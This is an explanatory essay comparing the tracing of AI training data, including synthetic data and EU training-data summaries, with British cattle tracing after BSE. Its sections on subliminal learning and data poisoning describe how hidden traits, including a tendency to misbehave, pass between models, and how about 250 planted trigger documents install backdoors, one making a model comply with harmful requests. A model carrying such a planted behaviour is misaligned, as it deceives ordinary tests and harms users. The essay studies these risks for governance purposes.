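*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that, in some settings, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone.

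*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that last claim. It analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network collapses if it learns, directly or through intermediaries, from a model that has no stable source of data. A model that trains only on the output of a stable model does not collapse, even with no real data of its own. If this is right, a "synthetic" label is little help to a developer, who needs to know which model generated the data and what that model had learned from.

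Developers generate synthetic data deliberately and in bulk. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes software that Nvidia maintains for this purpose, and engineers publish recipes for rewriting web pages into cleaner text and for generating trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers check and select what they generate and mix it with real data, so these datasets are very different from the unfiltered output in the collapse experiments.

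### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Model collapse is visible in a model's output, since anyone can see that a list of jackrabbits doesn't belong in a passage about churches. A second line of research found a hazard much more like a prion in feed. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

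The experiment is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, trains on the output of another, the teacher. It goes as follows:

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. A filter throws out every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, then ask it to name its favourite animal.
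5. A control student goes through the same training on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

The student names the teacher's animal much more often than the control does. Cloud and colleagues got similar results when the teacher generated computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when its trait was a tendency to misbehave instead of a favourite animal.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and tried other traits. Their largest effects came from politicians. After training on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a student version of Alibaba's Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers. The control student named him in about 0.06%.

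But the effect was uneven. Google's Gemma picked up traits more weakly than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral hardly picked them up at all. Qwen student models became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that favored those animals.

Inspecting the data didn't help. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a trait-carrying teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The signal isn't always so hard to detect. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in a teacher's lists with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher used each number. These scrambled lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, a family of small research models, and between 5% and 36% in another family, OLMo. Some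 of the signal therefore lies in how often each number appears, which an inspector could in principle compare with a clean sample from the same model.

Testing the student model may be more practical than testing its training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait without access to the training data, by examining how fine-tuning changed the student's parameters. An inspector would have to check for related traits too, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that they can transfer in clusters along with the teacher model's own trait.

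Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was 97.6% accurate at a letter-counting task answered ordinary, unrelated instructions. A student model trained on those answers scored 16.8 points higher on the task than it had before training. When a new teacher and its student were both fine-tuned in only one kind of layer, the student gained 32.5 points, reaching 59.8%.

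Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that any of this is robust. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. They found that the effect peaked at a middling size of add-on and vanished when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one set-up, a student model named wolves in about 50% of its answers, against 9% before training. The share fell to 20% when the standing instructions told the model that it was ChatGPT instead of Qwen, and to 13% with no standing instructions.

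Tang and colleagues later produced the effect with full fine-tuning, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. Calling the effect an artifact therefore seems too strong, but a developer could easily train on affected data and never see the trait.

### Shared base models

Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed between models only when the models shared a base model, meaning the same pretrained starting point. Their explanation is that giving the teacher a trait moves its parameters in a particular direction. A student that starts from the same parameters as the teacher moves partly in that direction when it learns to imitate the teacher, whatever the task. In a model with different parameters, that direction doesn't correspond to the trait.

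Other groups have also found that a teacher model's traits did not pass to a student built on a different base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats trained a Qwen student. The student named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% for untrained Qwen. In *Beyond Owls*, a student with a different base model from its teacher's scored 9.5% at letter counting, no better than before.

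In the most systematic test, Tang and colleagues trained thousands of student models in many settings and counted the runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did.

| What teacher and student have in common | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
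| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size of Pythia model | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Similarly, BSE crossed into cats and people, but much less readily than it spread among cattle.

The comparison with BSE fails when the process repeats, because recycling feed multiplied the prions, while subliminal traits don't appear to multiply. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an experiment that passed seven traits through successive generations of student models. The traits usually weakened or held steady. In the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which would at least warn a developer.

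### How many documents are enough

As far as is known, nobody puts subliminal traits into a corpus on purpose, but an attacker could plant documents in one. The closest AI equivalent to feeding calves measured doses is the experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

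One hundred documents did not work, but 250 did at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The outcome depended on the absolute amount of contamination, as it did for the calves. A feed mill divides a contaminated batch among many animals, so each one eats less of it, but a model trains on the entire corpus and takes in every poisoned document, however much clean text a developer adds.

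The calf experiments found no safe dose, whereas the models seem to have a threshold between 100 and 250 documents. But only 24 models received 100 documents. The smallest dose given to calves infected one in 15, and if 100 documents had worked on models at the same rate, the researchers could easily have missed it.

Souly and colleagues found that other planted behaviours, including one that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests, also depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour, whereas infected cattle never recovered.

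A poisoned model passes ordinary tests because it behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, a policy article from the University of Southampton, Sackley concludes that audits need to cover training data as well as model outputs. He complains that Britain had no standard or certificate for a trusted training dataset.

### What filtering achieves

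Filtering the corpus before training is the closest equivalent of a feed ban, and it works well for some kinds of material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text that served as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. The models lacked that knowledge, and it was hard to put back by fine-tuning. *DETER* (2026) summarises later work that filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which was better at removing the unwanted knowledge while keeping the rest. The benefit increased with model size and held despite labelling errors when the models had enough training.

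*Deep Ignorance* cites two studies in which models trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and then given safety training, were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. One proposed explanation is that a model needs some exposure to toxic text to learn to avoid it. Specialist knowledge, by contrast, comes from a small number of documents, much as the infectivity of a BSE carcass was concentrated in its brain and spinal cord.

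How good a filter has to be depends on the hazard. A filter that misses some weapons-related documents still keeps most of that knowledge out of a model, but a filter against data poisoning fails if it misses 250 planted documents among billions. In subliminal learning, a trait can get past even a perfect filter because the data doesn't refer to it. For example, a model can pick up another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the other model generated.

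Commercial filtering is fairly basic. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and left detectors for specific harms to future work.

### Nothing simple to ban

Britain could ban mammalian meal because all the dangerous feed contained it and farmers could do without it. Neither is true of synthetic data. Developers rely on it, most of it appears to be harmless, and its harms have no single cause. Models collapse because finite samples lose information, while subliminal traits pass from one model to another because the two share an ancestor. Documents planted in training data can also be written by people.

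The hazard of training on model output resembles that of recycled feed in two ways. A batch can be harmful even if it looks and tests the same as a clean one, and the risk depends on which model produced it and which model will train on it. The EU's ban on feeding a species to itself likewise depends on both the source of the feed and the animal that eats it.

An equivalent rule for AI would forbid training a model on the output of another model with the same base, which would outlaw a standard technique. Beam's developers trained a "safety teacher" from their own pretrained model, then distilled it and another teacher into the finished product. They wanted the safety teacher's behaviour to carry over, and a shared base may well have helped. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues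 warn that this technique also passes on unintended preferences, and does so more consistently than having the student copy text that the teacher wrote.

Beam's developers at least knew which models the teachers were. Someone who downloads a set of maths problems or coding solutions from the web may not know which model wrote them or what base model it was built on. The text is unlikely to reveal either, so the dataset has to come with that information.

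## What a cattle passport records, and what a training data summary records

Ear tags and paper passports have recorded information about British cattle since July 1996. Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies behind large AI models to publish a comparable record, a summary of the data used to train each model. The passport and the summary are both forms with set fields, so a reader can compare them line by line.

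### Two tags and a passport

A calf's number exists before the calf is born. Farmers may buy ear tags only from approved suppliers, which register the tags to the farm that ordered them. According to the government's guidance for England and Wales, *What to do after a calf is born*, each tag must show a crown, the letters UK, the herd's own mark and a six-digit number. The farmer fits a yellow tag in one ear and a second tag with the same number in the other within 20 days of the birth. Dairy calves must have the first tag within 36 hours, because farmers usually take them from their mothers very early and can then easily lose track of which calf belongs to which cow.

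The second tag is a spare. If a cow loses one tag, the farmer can read the number off the other and order a replacement. A parliamentary committee reported in 1990 that one in ten cattle lost their tags at some point in their lives. If one tag in ten falls out, and losing one doesn't make losing the other more likely, only about one cow in a hundred loses both.

The farmer then has seven more days to apply for a passport from the government's British Cattle Movement Service. According to *Tips to receive your passport quicker*, the service refuses any application that arrives after the 27th day. The passport records the calf's ear tag number, date of birth, sex and breed, its mother's number, and its present and past keepers, according to the National Audit Office's *Identifying and Tracking Livestock in England* (2003). Farmers can add the father's number if they know it. If a surrogate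 cow carried the calf, the Welsh Government's *Cattle passports* asks for the genetic mother's number as well as the birth mother's.

Of these fields, the date of birth and the mother's number were the most useful against BSE. For years after 1996, cattle more than thirty months old could not go into human food, and slaughterhouse staff used the date of birth to work out an animal's age. The mother's number helped officials find calves they had to cull because their mothers had BSE. The passport has no field for feed, the main route of infection.

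A signed passport travels with the animal, and nobody may alter it. Markets and slaughterhouses may accept an animal only if it has its tags and a matching passport. Inspectors at the slaughterhouse also check each animal's age from its teeth. A calf without a passport cannot legally leave the farm or enter the food chain, so a farmer who applies a day late may be unable to sell a healthy animal.

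### Why tracing waited until 1996

The government introduced cattle passports eight years after the first feed ban, although cattle had worn numbered tags for decades. It first required farmers to identify cattle in 1953, to help eradicate tuberculosis, and from 1960 farmers had to record every animal that arrived on or left their farm.

From the start, officials considered tracing the calves of sick cows. The BSE Inquiry's *Cattle Tracking* (1999), a draft account compiled largely from ministry papers, describes a meeting on 27 May 1988, seven weeks before the first feed ban. Keith Meldrum, a senior government vet, suggested restricting the calves' movement as soon as vets confirmed the disease in the mother, because otherwise the calves would be sold at market and vets would lose track of them. Donald Thompson, a junior agriculture minister, agreed that this should be "a second stage",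 to follow only if it proved necessary.

Officials suspected feed, and nobody had evidence that cows passed BSE to their calves. A month later, cattle breeders told officials that the planned restrictions already went further than the evidence justified. The government took powers to mark the calves of suspect cows and restrict their movement, but promised the industry it would use those powers only if evidence of transmission from cow to calf appeared.

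In February 1990 government vets produced a calculation that supported the delay. The average cow with BSE had produced 2.5 calves, and farmers kept only one calf in five for breeding. Even if every calf caught the disease from its mother, each case would lead to only 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 cases in the next generation of breeding cows. A thousand cases would lead to 500, then 250, and so on, for a total of about a thousand extra cases before the disease died out.

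The vets wrongly assumed that the feed ban had stopped new infections from feed, but calf records would not have stopped contamination at the feed mills. A more serious weakness is that the calculation covered only whether the epidemic would end, and left out the other four in five calves, most of which went for beef.

Officials would have missed many of the calves if they had needed to find them. Farmers had to keep movement records for only three years, but BSE takes about five years to appear. Most non-pedigree herds kept no breeding records, and a farmer who replaced a lost tag might use a new number. Peter Wilson, a professor who chaired an industry committee on cattle records, put the chance of tracing a BSE cow's offspring at no more than 50%. From October 1990 farmers had to record each calf's mother and keep their records for ten years, but the records stayed on the farm.

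In July 1990 the House of Commons Agriculture Committee called for a central database that would make every cow as traceable as a car. The ministry commissioned a study, whose interim report in May 1991 estimated that the database would cost up to £14 million to build and up to £6 million a year to run. The paper system was then handling about 2,500 tracings a year in a national herd of some 10 million, and the study estimated that it could handle no more than about 10,000.

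That August, Robert Lowson, an animal health official, drafted advice telling ministers that the database was not justified. Public concern had subsided, and he expected BSE cases to be falling by the time it was running. He later told the inquiry that the feed and offal bans applied to all cattle, so nobody needed to pick out particular animals. Peter Johnson, the consultant who had done the study, thought the draft was too strongly worded, because a database could help considerably with the next similar disease.

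Lowson was right that BSE could be beaten without a database, but he and his colleagues considered a database only as a tool for disease control, and Britain eventually needed one for trade. In June 1996 the EU made an effective system for identifying cattle and recording their movements a condition of lifting its ban on British beef, and Britain introduced passports the next month. Northern Ireland already had a database. Farmers Weekly's *MAFF blocked cattle tracking scheme, BSE inquiry told* reports that the database showed that farmers there had culled the calves of BSE cows, which helped win the EU's confidence.

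### Single cattle and batches of pigs

British farmers have never had to give every pig a number. They record pigs in batches, noting where each batch moved from and to, and on what day. When the National Audit Office reported in 2003, lambs had individual identities, but farmers still reported their movements by batch.

One reason pigs were not numbered individually, as cattle were, is that many more were added each year. England had about 5.5 million cattle in 2002 and added 2 million a year. It had 4.6 million pigs but added 9 million a year, because most pigs go to slaughter at about six months old. Numbering each pig would have taken more than four times as many tags and documents as cattle needed, for animals worth much less each.

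A batch record also loses less information about pigs than about cattle. Pigs in a batch have usually grown up together, eaten the same feed and gone to the same slaughterhouse in the same lorry, so a record of the group describes each pig almost as well as an individual record would. Two cows at the same market may differ in age by years and come from different farms.

The diseases also spread differently. Reporting rules for pigs date from outbreaks of swine vesicular disease in the early 1970s. That disease spreads from pig to pig, so vets have to treat the whole batch as exposed if one animal has it. BSE does not spread that way, so vets wanted to know when the few sick animals in a herd were born and which calves they had produced.

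### The EU template and OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.5

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the market, which the Act calls providers. These models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks. Providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for this summary, and the Commission's AI Office supervises its use.

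The table lists the main fields next to the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). OpenAI released the model in the EU on 23 April 2026, but the summary is dated 29 July. The Commission wants a summary to be public by the day of release.

| Field | What the provider must give | What OpenAI gave for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three bands for each type of content | The top band for text, images, audio and video |
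| Base model | Its name, if the new model is a modification of it | None |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, a general description of the rest | "Text from Common Crawl" |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of content | "Other" |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already public | No names |
| Crawled data | Crawler names, dates, and the top 10% of website domains by amount of content | GPTBot, about 2018 to December 2025, and kinds of website |
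| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that produced it, and information about any others | GPT-5.4, and unnamed "internal and third-party models" |
| Copyright opt-outs and illegal content | A description of the measures taken | Respect for websites' instructions to crawlers, and several kinds of filter |

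The size bands are very wide. For text, the lowest ends at 1 billion tokens, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, a ten-thousandfold range. The top band has no upper limit. It starts at 10 trillion tokens for text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each for audio and video. The provider chooses a band based on the total from all its sources and doesn't have to give each source's share, so a reader cannot tell whether synthetic data made up 1% of GPT-5.5's text or half of it.

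A public dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of all the public data of one type in the corpus. OpenAI names one, Common Crawl, without a link, dates or a version. Common Crawl has published many dated crawls, and *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, points out that without the version nobody can look up which pages were in the training data. OpenAI also reports using public image datasets but names none. Unless it used at least 34 of them, its list is incomplete, because with 33 or fewer, at least one must supply more than 3% of the public image data.

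The most demanding part of the form is the rule on domains, which are websites' basic addresses, such as example.com. Large companies must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. OpenAI gives only categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The Commission left some room for this, because its notice describes a summary in "narrative form" while the form requires a list. The AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the sites it crawled. Owners of small websites would learn very little even from a complete top-10% list, since most of their sites would fall in the other 90%.

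OpenAI names GPTBot as its crawler, but the crawling period it gives starts about five years before August 2023, when the company made GPTBot public and told website owners how to block it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a period starting in March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. Someone else must have collected the earliest material, but OpenAI doesn't say who in either document.

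For licensed data, the Commission asks only for a yes or no and the type of content, because it reasons that the rights holders are parties to the contracts and already know. That is true of a newspaper group, but less so of a freelance writer whose articles the group has licensed. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", instead of ticking yes or no, and explained that it has "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

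The fields for the base model and for synthetic data are the closest to the passport's entry for the mother. OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 is not a modification of an earlier model, and that GPT-5.4 produced some of its training data. For GPT-6 Astra, it names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. A reader can draw a partial family tree from these answers, and would need this kind of information to judge whether a trait could have passed from one model to another. The tree has gaps because OpenAI does not name the internal and third-party models. Providers also don't have to report a model in the synthetic data field if they used it only to clean or enrich existing data, for example by writing captions for pictures.

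Apart from these names and the dates, the GPT-6 Astra summary repeats the GPT-5.5 text almost word for word. Someone with only the two data descriptions could not tell the corpora apart.

The Commission asked for so little partly because the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets and says the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". A developer's choice and mix of data helps make its model better than a rival's. The Commission also gives providers until August 2027 to write summaries for models released before August 2025, and lets them declare gaps where the information no longer exists or would be too hard to recover. Meldrum raised a similar problem in 1991, when he warned that a cattle database would take years to become useful because past movements could not be added to it.

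### What a rights holder could not learn

Suppose a food writer in Denmark has published her recipes on her website since 2015. She learns the name of OpenAI's crawler from the GPT-5.5 summary, so she can search her server logs for its visits and block it in future. But a visit doesn't prove that OpenAI kept the page or trained on it.

She cannot learn whether her site was crawled or whether another company sold OpenAI a dataset that included her recipes. She also cannot tell whether the recipes came in through Common Crawl, though she could check its public index if OpenAI named the crawls it used. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain, but this is voluntary. The AI Office will not check whether a provider used particular works.

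Even if OpenAI told her that it never used her domain, she would not know whether it had used her recipes, because other websites may have copied them.

### What counts as one item

A cow has a date of birth and a date of death, and cannot be in two herds at once. A recipe can be on forty websites, and each copy may differ a little. Filtering changes each copy again, and the copy left after deduplication (the removal of repeats) may not be the original. During training, the developer cuts long documents into pieces and joins short ones together.

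Deduplication can break the link between a text and its owner. If the software keeps a recipe aggregator's copy instead of the one on the writer's own site, the record will show the aggregator's address. The writer may have blocked every AI crawler on her site, but OpenAI says it looks for opt-out signals by domain, and the aggregator's domain may have none.

Developers could record training data by document, by dataset version or by source. The usual tool for documents is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a different one. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, has 10 billion documents. At 32 bytes each, their hashes would take 320 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Developers already use hashes to find illegal material, and OpenAI lists "hash-matching" among its measures.

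The difficulty is deciding when two files are the same document. An exact hash fails as soon as software removes a menu from the page. Deduplication programs therefore estimate how much two texts overlap. They break each text into short runs of words, and calculate

similarity = runs found in both texts / runs found in either text.

A document's identity, unlike a cow's, can depend on a similarity threshold. A recipe article of 1,000 words contains 996 runs of five words. If a copy keeps only the first 800 words, it has 796 runs, all of them in the original, so the similarity is 796/996, or about 0.80. Developers commonly treat two pages as duplicates above roughly 0.7 or 0.8, so this pair would probably count as one document. But if a 2,000-word blog post quotes 100 words of the article, the two share only 96 of their 2,896 combined runs, a similarity of 0.03, and the program treats them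 as unrelated.

| Unit | What identifies it | What the record misses | Livestock equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | A hash of the text | Edited, shortened and quoted copies | One cow with its own number |
| Dataset version | Name and date, such as one monthly crawl | Which documents later filters removed | A batch of pigs |
| Source | A domain or a licensor | Copies that appear elsewhere | The herd mark, without the animal's number |

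Tracking by document therefore matches the cattle model, and tracking by dataset version matches the pig model. A publisher can keep a copy of an old crawl, and anyone can search it for a web address, whereas nobody can examine a batch of pigs after slaughter. So a dated name can lead to individual documents that nobody has numbered, as long as the publisher keeps that version unchanged.

OpenAI's entry for Common Crawl falls short of the standard for pigs because it lacks a date, which the record of a pig movement includes. Adding the crawl dates would take OpenAI almost no effort and would help rights holders more than any other small change to the summary.

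The best unit to track also depends on the kind of data. Web pages resemble cattle, because each has its own owner and history, and neighbouring pages in the corpus may come from unrelated sources. Synthetic data resembles pigs. If one model wrote a million maths problems under the same instructions, they share any traits they got from that model, so one record naming the model, its base model and the date would cover them all.

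## Recording each transfer along the chain

A cow's ear tag number or a web crawl's date helps an investigator only if people record it each time the cow or the data changes hands. Since September 1998, British farmers, markets and slaughterhouses have had to report each transfer of cattle to the Cattle Tracing System.

### Two reports for every move

Suppose a farmer in Cumbria sells a young bullock through a market to a farmer in Yorkshire, who fattens it and sends it to slaughter at the age of two. The National Audit Office describes the reports that people have to make about a typical animal like this one:

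1. The Cumbrian farmer tags the newborn calf and applies for a passport. The British Cattle Movement Service scans the application into the database, checks it and sends the passport back.
2. When the bullock leaves for the market, the farmer reports an "off" movement.
3. The market reports that the bullock has passed through.
4. The Yorkshire farmer takes the bullock home and reports an "on" movement.
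5. Months later, the Yorkshire farmer reports another "off" movement, and the passport goes to the slaughterhouse with the animal.
6. The slaughterhouse adds the details of the slaughter to the passport and returns it to the Movement Service.

Every report includes the ear tag number, so officials can trace where each animal lived and when. In 2003, when the audit office published its report, keepers had three days to report a move. This was too slow for foot-and-mouth disease, which can spread through several farms in that time, but the delay hardly mattered for BSE, which takes years to appear.

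The Cumbrian farmer reported to the database that the bullock had left, but not where it was going. The Yorkshire farmer reported that it had arrived, but not where it came from. Each kept the missing location in the farm's own records. This design was weak because officials could reconstruct the journey only by matching the two reports. If the Yorkshire farmer forgot to send one, the bullock might seem to have left Cumbria and arrived nowhere. A single report from the buyer, covering both ends of the journey, would have been enough. England now plans to adopt "whole movement reporting", which the Livestock Information Service's *LIS cattle support* lists among the coming rule changes.

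Farmers did not have to report cattle moves between officially linked holdings to the database. A farmer who managed several pieces of land as one unit could ask for them to be linked. In 2003 there were 7,000 linked holdings, with 1.3 million cattle, and some included land many miles apart.

According to FarmingUK's *New cattle reporting system clears key hurdle ahead of 2027 rollout* (2026), the government plans to replace the Cattle Tracing System in England during 2027 and expects to make electronic tags compulsory for newborn calves there that year. Welsh cattle records are due to move to a separate database from November 2026, according to the Welsh Government's *Cattle reporting is moving to EIDCymru* (2026). Once both changes are complete, a cow sold from England to Wales will pass from one database to another.

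### Beef labels, mince and Japan's ten-digit number

The slaughterhouse records each animal's number, and the Rural Payments Agency's *Celebrating 25 years of the British Cattle Movement Service* (2023) explains that this makes it possible to trace the beef. After slaughter, tracing depends on labels. Under EU Regulation 1760/2000, the label must carry a code that links the beef to an animal or group of animals. It must also name the countries where the cattle were born, reared and slaughtered and where the meat was cut, and give the approval numbers of the slaughterhouse and cutting plant.

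The code on a steak may identify a group of animals instead of a single one. A cutting plant may treat all the carcasses it cuts up together as one batch of up to a day's production, so the code may lead to one bullock or to everything the plant cut up that day.

Mince is harder to trace, because processors make it from the trimmings of many carcasses. Suppose a plant takes 25 kg of trimmings from each of 200 carcasses, mixes the five tonnes and fills 10,000 half-kilo packs. If officials later find that one of the animals was infected, all 10,000 packs are suspect, although its trimmings would have filled only 50. The code on a single pack leads back to all 200 animals.

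After the meat is mixed, officials can still look up each of the 200 animals and see its age, its mother and its previous farms, which may quickly narrow the search. But no records can show which packs contain meat from the infected animal. The plant could reduce the number of suspect packs only by mixing smaller batches. With 20 carcasses in each batch, 1,000 packs would be suspect. The EU's labelling rules allow for mixing, so the label on a pack of mince does not have to identify the plants or list the countries of birth and rearing separately.

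Japan lets shoppers look up the animal their beef came from. It found its first case of BSE in September 2001, and in 2003 it passed a law that gave every head of cattle in the country a ten-digit number. Since December 2004 shops have had to display the number on domestic beef. A shopper can type it into a public website and see the animal's date of birth, sex, breed and mother's number, where it lived and when it went to slaughter. In England, only government and other official bodies will be able to see the records in the new cattle database.

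Even so, Japan's law exempts mince and small trimmings. It also lets a shop display a lot number that covers up to 50 animals. Japan made individual tracing work for steak but, like other countries, not for mince.

### One step back, one step forward

Most food isn't individually tagged the way cattle are, so the EU adopted a simpler rule for the whole food industry. Article 18 of Regulation 178/2002, which took effect in 2005, requires every food and feed business to be able to identify its suppliers and the other businesses it supplied. Shops do not have to identify customers who are members of the public. The law firm William Fry's *Traceability in the Food Chain* (2013) traces the rule to the food crises of the 1990s, particularly BSE.

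The rule covers feed as well as food, so it partly fills a gap in the cattle passport, which doesn't record what the animal ate. A mill operator now has to know which farms bought its pellets and which firms sold it the ingredients.

No one has a record of the full chain. An investigator asks the shop who supplied the beef, then asks that supplier the same question, and so on. The rule costs businesses little to follow because invoices and delivery notes already contain most of the information. But each business uses its own batch codes, so a missing record can end the search. When a report is missing from the cattle database, the next one still has the same ear tag number, and the investigator can keep tracing the animal.

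Article 18 also does not require a business to trace ingredients inside its factory. The business has to know who delivered its chicken and who bought its ready meals, but not which delivery went into which meal. Watson's *How tricky will it be to comply with new EU traceability rules* gives an example. A factory might work out when it made a meal by counting back 15 days from the date on the pack. If that day's sauce contained slightly older vegetables, the factory would have shortened the shelf life to 14 days, and the count would lead to the wrong batch. The EU tightened the rule for food of animal origin in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 931/2011* (2011), which also requires sellers to pass on a description, the quantity, the date of dispatch and a batch reference.

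### One web page through two models

The Danish food writer's recipes could pass through a similar chain. Suppose Common Crawl copies one of her pages, a research group filters the crawl into a cleaner dataset, and a developer adds that dataset to its training corpus and trains a model. The developer then uses the model to write synthetic data, and a second company trains its own model on that data. The table shows what records exist today for each of these six transfers.

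| Transfer | Records that exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Website to crawl | The page's address and the time of the copy, in Common Crawl's public index | The owner's name and any permission |
| Crawl to filtered dataset | In some public datasets, the address and date of each text | In most private datasets, any record that outsiders can see |
| Filtered dataset to corpus | The developer's own files | Any public list of documents |
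| Corpus to first model | The developer's training logs | The effect of each document on the model |
| First model to synthetic data | The developer's record of which model it used | A label that stays with the text |
| Synthetic data to second model | The first model's name, if the second company publishes an EU summary | Any mention of the recipe |

The early records are better than the public debate about AI suggests. C4, the filtered dataset that Google built from Common Crawl, has a web address and a date for every text, so anyone can check whether it includes a particular page. The address works like an ear tag because it stays the same from one dataset to the next, but it is less reliable, since deduplication may have kept somebody else's copy of the text.

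Outsiders can't trace a dataset after it enters a private corpus. Keeping a corpus private is a choice, since some research groups publish theirs. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, releases the corpora of its OLMo models, so for those models the food writer could follow her page through the first four transfers.

Training corresponds to mincing, but it mixes the ingredients much more thoroughly. A pack of mince contains meat from some of the cattle in its batch, whereas every answer from a model depends on parameters that the whole corpus helped to set. Records can therefore show that the recipe was in the corpus, but not that it contributed to a given answer. After the fifth transfer, even a record of the recipe's presence becomes hard to interpret. The synthetic data may be a million maths problems, and the second model's only connection to the recipe is that the first model learned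 from it.

One careless party can also break the trail. If each of the six transfers had a 90% chance of leaving a usable record, and gaps occurred independently, the chance of a complete trail would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 95% per transfer, it would be about 74%. A one-step rule that covers only the large AI companies would leave out some of the parties in the middle.

### How EU training data summaries refer to one another

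Two rules for the public summaries that the AI Act requires work like "one step back". If a company changes another company's model enough to become the provider of the result, the European Commission asks it to report only the data it used for the change. It must also name the original model and link to that model's summary if there is one. A company that releases several versions of its own model can publish a summary for each version that covers only the extra data and refers back to the original. Providers that keep training a released model must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a significant difference.

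Few modified models will have a summary under this rule. Under Commission guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that. A firm that fine-tunes a model for customer service will usually not have to report anything, and if somebody else builds on its model, the record of training data may end there.

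The other rule covers synthetic data that a provider generates or pays someone to generate. The provider must name every model on the market that it used and link to that model's summary. For a model that is not on the market, it must give some information, which should include a general description of the training data if the provider knows it and rights holders need it. The Commission wants to prevent providers from using synthetic data to get around the rest of the form. Without this rule, a company could train a model on pirated books, keep it private and train a second model on its output, and the second model's summary would not mention books.

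The rule has a large gap. If a provider downloads synthetic data that someone else has published, it reports the data as a public dataset, and that part of the form does not ask which model generated it. Without that information, nobody can judge the risk of subliminal learning.

Neither rule requires anyone to trace forward. OpenAI has to say that GPT-5.4 helped to train GPT-5.5, but it does not have to list other companies' models that learned from GPT-5.4. However, the summaries are public, so anyone could collect them all, search for "GPT-5.4" and produce the forward list. The public cannot do this for a batch of sausages, because food businesses' records are not public. At present the list would be incomplete. The AI Accountability Lab assessed 39 summaries when enforcement began in August 2026 and counted another 20 as missing.

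### Bills of materials and a provenance standard

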